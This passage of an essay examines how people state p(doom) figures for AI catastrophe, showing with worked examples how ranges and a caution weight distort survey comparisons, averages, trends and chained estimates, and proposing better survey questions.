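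Researchers could vary the audience by telling a random half of a panel that ministers will read their individual answers and the other half that their answers will stay confidential. People who worry about leaving the public unprepared might give ministers a higher number, while those who worry about a false alarm might give a lower one. Lying or concern for reputation could also shift the number. Researchers should therefore first ask everyone, confidentially, for the range of probabilities they find credible. If someone's number for ministers falls outside that range, they are not choosing among probabilities they find credible.

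## How reporting choices distort comparisons and averages

Until researchers run tests like these, readers can only compare p(doom) figures as people state them. Suppose that Carla finds 2% to 20% credible and leans strongly towards the bad end, with an alpha of 0.9. Dev finds 10% to 51% credible and leans towards the good end, with an alpha of 0.2. Their numbers are

Carla: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

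Dev: 0.2 × 51% + 0.8 × 10% = 18.2%

Dev thinks catastrophe could be more likely than not, and Carla rejects anything above 20%, yet a journalist would report that they agree. People with the same range can just as easily seem to disagree. The earlier pair both found 2% to 30% credible, but one said 3% and the other said 25%.

The stated number depends on the low end, the high end and alpha, and a reader who knows only the number cannot work out any of the three. Even a long record of someone's choices may not reveal them, since Ana and Ben made the same decisions with different ranges and alphas.

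Comparisons can go wrong even if only some people report this way. If Dev had a precise credence of 18.2% rather than a range, a reader still could not tell the two apart.

### Means, medians and spread

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 80 consider probabilities from 1% to 9% credible and report the midpoint, 5%. The other 20 consider probabilities from 1% to 81% credible. If these 20 answer a quarter of the way up their range (an alpha of 0.25), they report 21% and the survey's mean is 8.2%. If they answer three-quarters of the way up (an alpha of 0.75), they report 61% and the mean is 16.2%. The median is 5% in both cases.

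*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that AI researchers in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Those two figures cannot show whether caution produced the highest answers.

A cautious minority has little effect on the median, but a habit that most respondents share can shift it. If all 100 people had an alpha of 0.75, the median would rise to 7%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the 2023 survey considers a different problem, that unconcerned people may have dropped out. The medians for the survey's extinction questions stay at 5% even on pessimistic assumptions about who left. This eases the concern about dropouts but doesn't show how respondents chose their numbers.

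Researchers also cannot correct a mean by subtracting a typical amount of caution. Suppose half the respondents find 4% to 6% credible and half find 1% to 41% credible. If the first half have an alpha of 0.2 and the second half 0.8, they report 4.4% and 33%, with a mean of 18.7%. If the alphas are the other way round, they report 5.6% and 9%, with a mean of 7.3%. The ranges and the average alpha of 0.5 are the same in both cases, but the mean is higher when the respondents with the wider range are also the more cautious ones.

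Differences in alpha can also make survey respondents seem to disagree about AI more than they do. But they cannot explain every gap, because someone choosing from a range of 1% to 30% won't say one in a million. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 2022 tournament's answers on extinction from AI were about one in a million and 37%. For caution alone to produce that spread, participants would have to share an enormous range, and those at the bottom would need an alpha of almost zero. Different beliefs and different ways of handling tiny numbers are more likely explanations for much of the spread.

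Estimates can also agree closely without being well informed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a question about human extinction or similar disempowerment. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were trained on much of the same text, so they may be repeating a figure that people often state.

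### Trends

A survey's results can change from year to year because different people answer. Suppose everyone finds any probability from 1% to 30% credible. In the first year, 70 of 100 panellists give the top of that range a weight (alpha) of 0.25 and say 8.25%, while 30 give it a weight of 0.75 and say 22.75%. The next year, the proportions are reversed. The median rises from 8.25% to 22.75% and the mean from 12.6% to 18.4%, although the evidence and everyone's range are the same.

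Real panels differ in many ways. Before the Harvard event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. Besides the self-selected audience and the added word "unimpeded", *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that people picked a band instead of writing a number and that AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. With so many other differences, a difference in caution would be hard to detect.

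Asking the same people again helps, because reporting habits can persist, as they do among economic forecasters. But even if each person's alpha, the weight they put on the top of their range, stays constant, it can still distort the change in their answers. Suppose new research narrows everyone's range from 1%–30% to 5%–20%. Someone with an alpha of 0.9 goes from 27.1% down to 18.5%, and someone with an alpha of 0.1 goes from 3.9% up to 6.5%. A reader might think one became less worried and the other more worried because they learned different things, when both learned the same thing.

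### Comparing AI with well-measured risks

Caution shifts an estimate more when the uncertainty is greater. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, distinguishes the level of caution, which is how unlikely the estimate is to be too low, from the amount, which is how far the estimate lies above the central value. In his example, physicists know the speed of light so precisely that a figure with only a 1% chance of being too low might exceed the best estimate of 186,300 miles per second by just one mile per second.

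The danger from asteroids is well measured. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The table compares invented ranges for AI, an asteroid catastrophe and another well-measured hazard.

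| Hazard | Credal range | Report with alpha 0.1 | Report with alpha 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | 0.9 to 1.1 in a million | 0.92 in a million | 1.08 in a million |
| Another well-measured hazard | 9% to 11% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| AI | 1% to 30% | 3.9% | 27.1% |

To someone with an alpha of 0.1, an AI catastrophe looks about 42,000 times as likely as the asteroid strike. To someone with an alpha of 0.9, it looks about 250,000 times as likely. Almost all of the difference comes from the AI figure. Whether an AI catastrophe looks more or less likely than the other well-measured hazard also depends on alpha.

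A government should not ignore a risk just because the range of estimates is wide. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that a solid case for a very unlikely event is less useful for decisions than many speculative cases for a larger risk. Comparing AI with asteroids is misleading only if the government treats a cautious number for AI and a central number for asteroids as the same kind of estimate.

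### Chains of estimates

Some forecasters split an AI catastrophe into steps that must all happen, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the estimates. Small choices at each step can then have a large effect on the result. If a forecaster finds anything from 50% to 80% credible for each of six steps, using the low end throughout gives about 1.6%, while using the high end gives about 26%.

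| Number used for every step | Product of six steps |
|---|---|
| High end, 80% | 26% |
| Midpoint, 65% | 7.5% |
| Low end, 50% | 1.6% |

The high end of each step is only 1.6 times the low end, but the products differ by a factor of about 17.

The result also depends on when the forecaster applies caution. Applying an alpha of 0.75 to each step puts each at 72.5%, and the product is 14.5%. If the same person works out the overall range of 1.6% to 26% before applying that alpha, the answer is 20%. A survey that asks about each step could therefore get a different answer from one that asks for the total, even if the respondent's beliefs and attitude are the same.

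The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey in which 42 people estimated the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, given that humanity builds artificial general intelligence. They also estimated the total probability directly. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average estimates for the six steps gives 18.7%. Caution would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is weak evidence of caution. People who gave a high answer for one step may have given high answers for the others, and multiplying group averages would then give a lower figure than multiplying each person's answers and averaging the results.

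The essay puts much more emphasis on the uncertainty in each step. The overall risk is high only if every step has a high probability, so one step with a very low probability is enough to make it low. After modelling this uncertainty, the essay reaches a best estimate of about 1.6% and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The match with the low-end product in the table is a coincidence. A report of "what respondents think" could therefore give 23%, 19% or 2% from the same survey, depending on the method.

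American regulators had the same problem when they estimated cancer risks. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency made a cautious assumption at each stage of an estimate, from a factory's emissions to how results in mice carry over to people. Each assumption might look sensible by itself, but if five independent factors are each set at twice their expected value, their product is 32 times its expected value. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts considered two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

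Finkel replies that such chains may be less cautious than they look. When a quantity might be ten times higher or lower than the middle estimate, the few very large possibilities raise the average to about 14 times the middle, so a figure at the 90th percentile, 19 times the middle, is not far above the average. His reply may hold for chemicals, but it does little to justify multiplying the high ends of the six steps. If each step's true probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 80%, independently of the others, the average product is 7.5%. If the steps are all high or all low together, it is 9.6%, far below the 26% produced by multiplying the high ends.

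### Counting caution twice

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that caution belongs in the decision, not the estimate. EPA scientists usually gave the agency's leaders only a "plausible upper bound" on a risk, without the most likely figure. An official who then added a safety margin would count caution twice.

The same could happen with p(doom). Suppose an adviser finds 1% to 30% credible and tells a minister 27.1%. The minister takes this as a central estimate and, to be safe, plans for twice that risk, about 54%, although the adviser finds nothing above 30% credible. If the adviser had reported the midpoint, 15.5%, the same doubling would have given 31%.

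Cautious estimates can also rank risks in the wrong order. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is actually twice as dangerous as substance B, but scientists overestimate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators ban B and people switch to A, more of them will get cancer. A government that compared a high-end estimate of AI risk with a central estimate of pandemic risk could make a similar mistake.

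Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely terrible can count it as a worse outcome when weighing harms and benefits, without raising its probability. Nichols and Zeckhauser give a similar answer to people who think officials should exaggerate cancer risks because cancer is an especially bad way to die. In their example, a city that cares most about its poorest pupils should value those pupils' progress in reading more highly, rather than exaggerate how well the reading programme designed for them works.

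Double counting can also make people too relaxed about the risk. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* contrasts a "conservative predictor", who avoids claims that sound extreme, with a conservative decision-maker, who prepares for extreme possibilities, like an engineer who designs a bridge to hold tanks even if most of the traffic will be minivans. If a researcher lowers an estimate to 2% to avoid sounding extreme, and a minister then halves it on the assumption that experts tend to be alarmist, the government acts on 1%.

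Readers who suspect exaggeration do discount the estimates they are given. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect officials to do this with assessors who always overstate risks. A commenter on *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs* considers it reasonable to discount numbers that have little evidence behind them. But readers can't choose the right discount without knowing whether the speaker overstated or understated the probability, and by how much.

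Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend reporting the average instead. If scientists are 90% sure that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and 10% sure that it causes ten, the average is 1.9 per 100,000. People who can average their estimates, as Ord did, can follow this advice, but someone who has only a range cannot. In the Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a 1987 exchange of letters, Hugh Conway of the US workplace safety agency objected that so many steps are uncertain that attaching probabilities to them might improve little. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged the difficulty and called their approach a long-term goal, but said agencies could already remove the more obvious exaggerations.

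### When a cautious number is good advice

Finkel defends cautious figures with the example of a traveller catching a plane. Her adviser doesn't know whether the airport queue will take 20 minutes or no time at all. She would want the adviser to allow for 20 minutes rather than ten, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early.

The airport example works well because the adviser is speaking to one person about one decision, and both know which mistake is worse. The traveller will also act directly on the answer and is unlikely to add a second safety margin. A researcher who privately advises a minister on whether to fund an emergency plan may be in a similar position. Someone who gives a p(doom) on a podcast is not, because the listeners face different decisions and some will add their own caution.

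Even in the airport case, the adviser could give the traveller enough information to choose how much extra time to allow. The National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, a reply to Finkel in the same report, suggests telling her that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a 10-to-30-minute delay and a less than 5% chance that it takes over an hour. The reply warns that if officials receive only one cautious number, whoever picks the cautious assumptions also determines the policy.

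Finkel wants the EPA to say clearly that its estimates are meant to be cautious, so his defence gives little support to a p(doom) stated without that explanation. An adviser who says "plan for a 25% risk" is openly giving advice, which isn't true of one who just says "the risk is 25%".

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. They consider three ways to justify such a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, but nothing similar to AI extinction has happened. Another way is to reason from a reliable theory, as with asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

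A forecaster whose caution turns every one-in-a-million risk into 1% could still have an excellent track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling from their scores which is better, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under a common logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

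Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high numbers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so they think a forecaster with a range should report the higher end. The penalty is a good reason not to say 0%, but it doesn't justify reporting the higher end, because someone with a range of 1% to 30% can avoid it by saying 1%. Reporting 30% makes sense for a forecaster who follows maxmin. Someone who can average the range and wants the best expected score should report the average, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote.

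Their doubts about surveys are better founded. They say governments should ignore aggregate numbers from researchers, because most forecasters may share the same biases, which averaging would not remove.

They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might understate the risk because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof. This is also a judgement about which mistake is worse, though they make it openly and apply it to the decision. A reader replied below the essay that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower, and that policies should work well whether the risk is high or negligible.

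Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean.

She also values changes in forecasts. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some news outlets were still predicting no invasion, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70%. That forecast had a deadline, and everyone soon learned the outcome. Forecasters of extinction get no such correction, so a bias in their forecasts could last indefinitely.

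Numbers can also reveal inconsistent estimates, as in Hickman's example about AI. One person puts the risk at one in a million, but also gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These figures conflict, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the total at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have spotted the conflict if the person had used words such as "negligible" and "unlikely".

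### Better questions for surveys

A survey could ask each person for a low end, a best guess and a high end. Carla would answer 2%, 18.2% and 20%, and Dev would answer 10%, 18.2% and 51%, so readers could see that their beliefs differ. The survey could publish the average low end, 6%, and the average high end, 35.5%, next to the average best guess.

Ranges can also show changes that single numbers don't. When language models reasoned for longer about extinction, their single-number estimates barely changed, but their ranges widened, mostly towards higher risk.

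This remedy has limits. People may interpret "low end" differently, so the survey should define it, for example as the lowest probability they would not call unreasonable. Some may give a range that excludes their own best guess, as happened in the dementia survey, and cautious people may raise the high end. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that officials given only a huge range have to make scientific judgements themselves. The best guess is therefore still useful, and so is any view about which parts of the range deserve more trust.

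Researchers should also say what the number is for. They could ask respondents to estimate the probability without adjusting it for whether overestimating or underestimating would be worse, and ask separately which would be worse. Nobody has shown that respondents to AI surveys would follow this instruction, but readers would at least know what the answer is supposed to mean. The question should also say which precautions to assume. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that an asteroid estimate can leave out human action, whereas AI developers work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Respondents may differ in whether they include that work in their estimates.

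A commenter on AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests starting with the decision, since people care about p(doom) mainly because it affects what they would give up to reduce the risk. In the earlier example, a pause in AI development was worth having if the risk exceeded 10%. Someone with a range of 12% to 30% would support the pause whatever their alpha, and someone with a range of 1% to 8% would oppose it. Alpha matters only when the range includes 10%, so a survey could ask people whether they are sure the risk is above 10%, sure it is below, or unsure.

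This would also reduce misunderstandings about what counts as a high number. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve the label for people with a p(doom) about a thousand times lower.

Finally, researchers could publish individual answers. Readers could then check whether a few high numbers pull up the mean, and whether a trend comes from people changing their minds or from new people joining the panel. The file would also need each person's range, because Carla and Dev would still look identical if it listed only their best guesses, and readers could not detect caution. Publishing names could lead people to adjust their answers for an audience. A code for each respondent would let readers follow the same person from year to year without identifying them.
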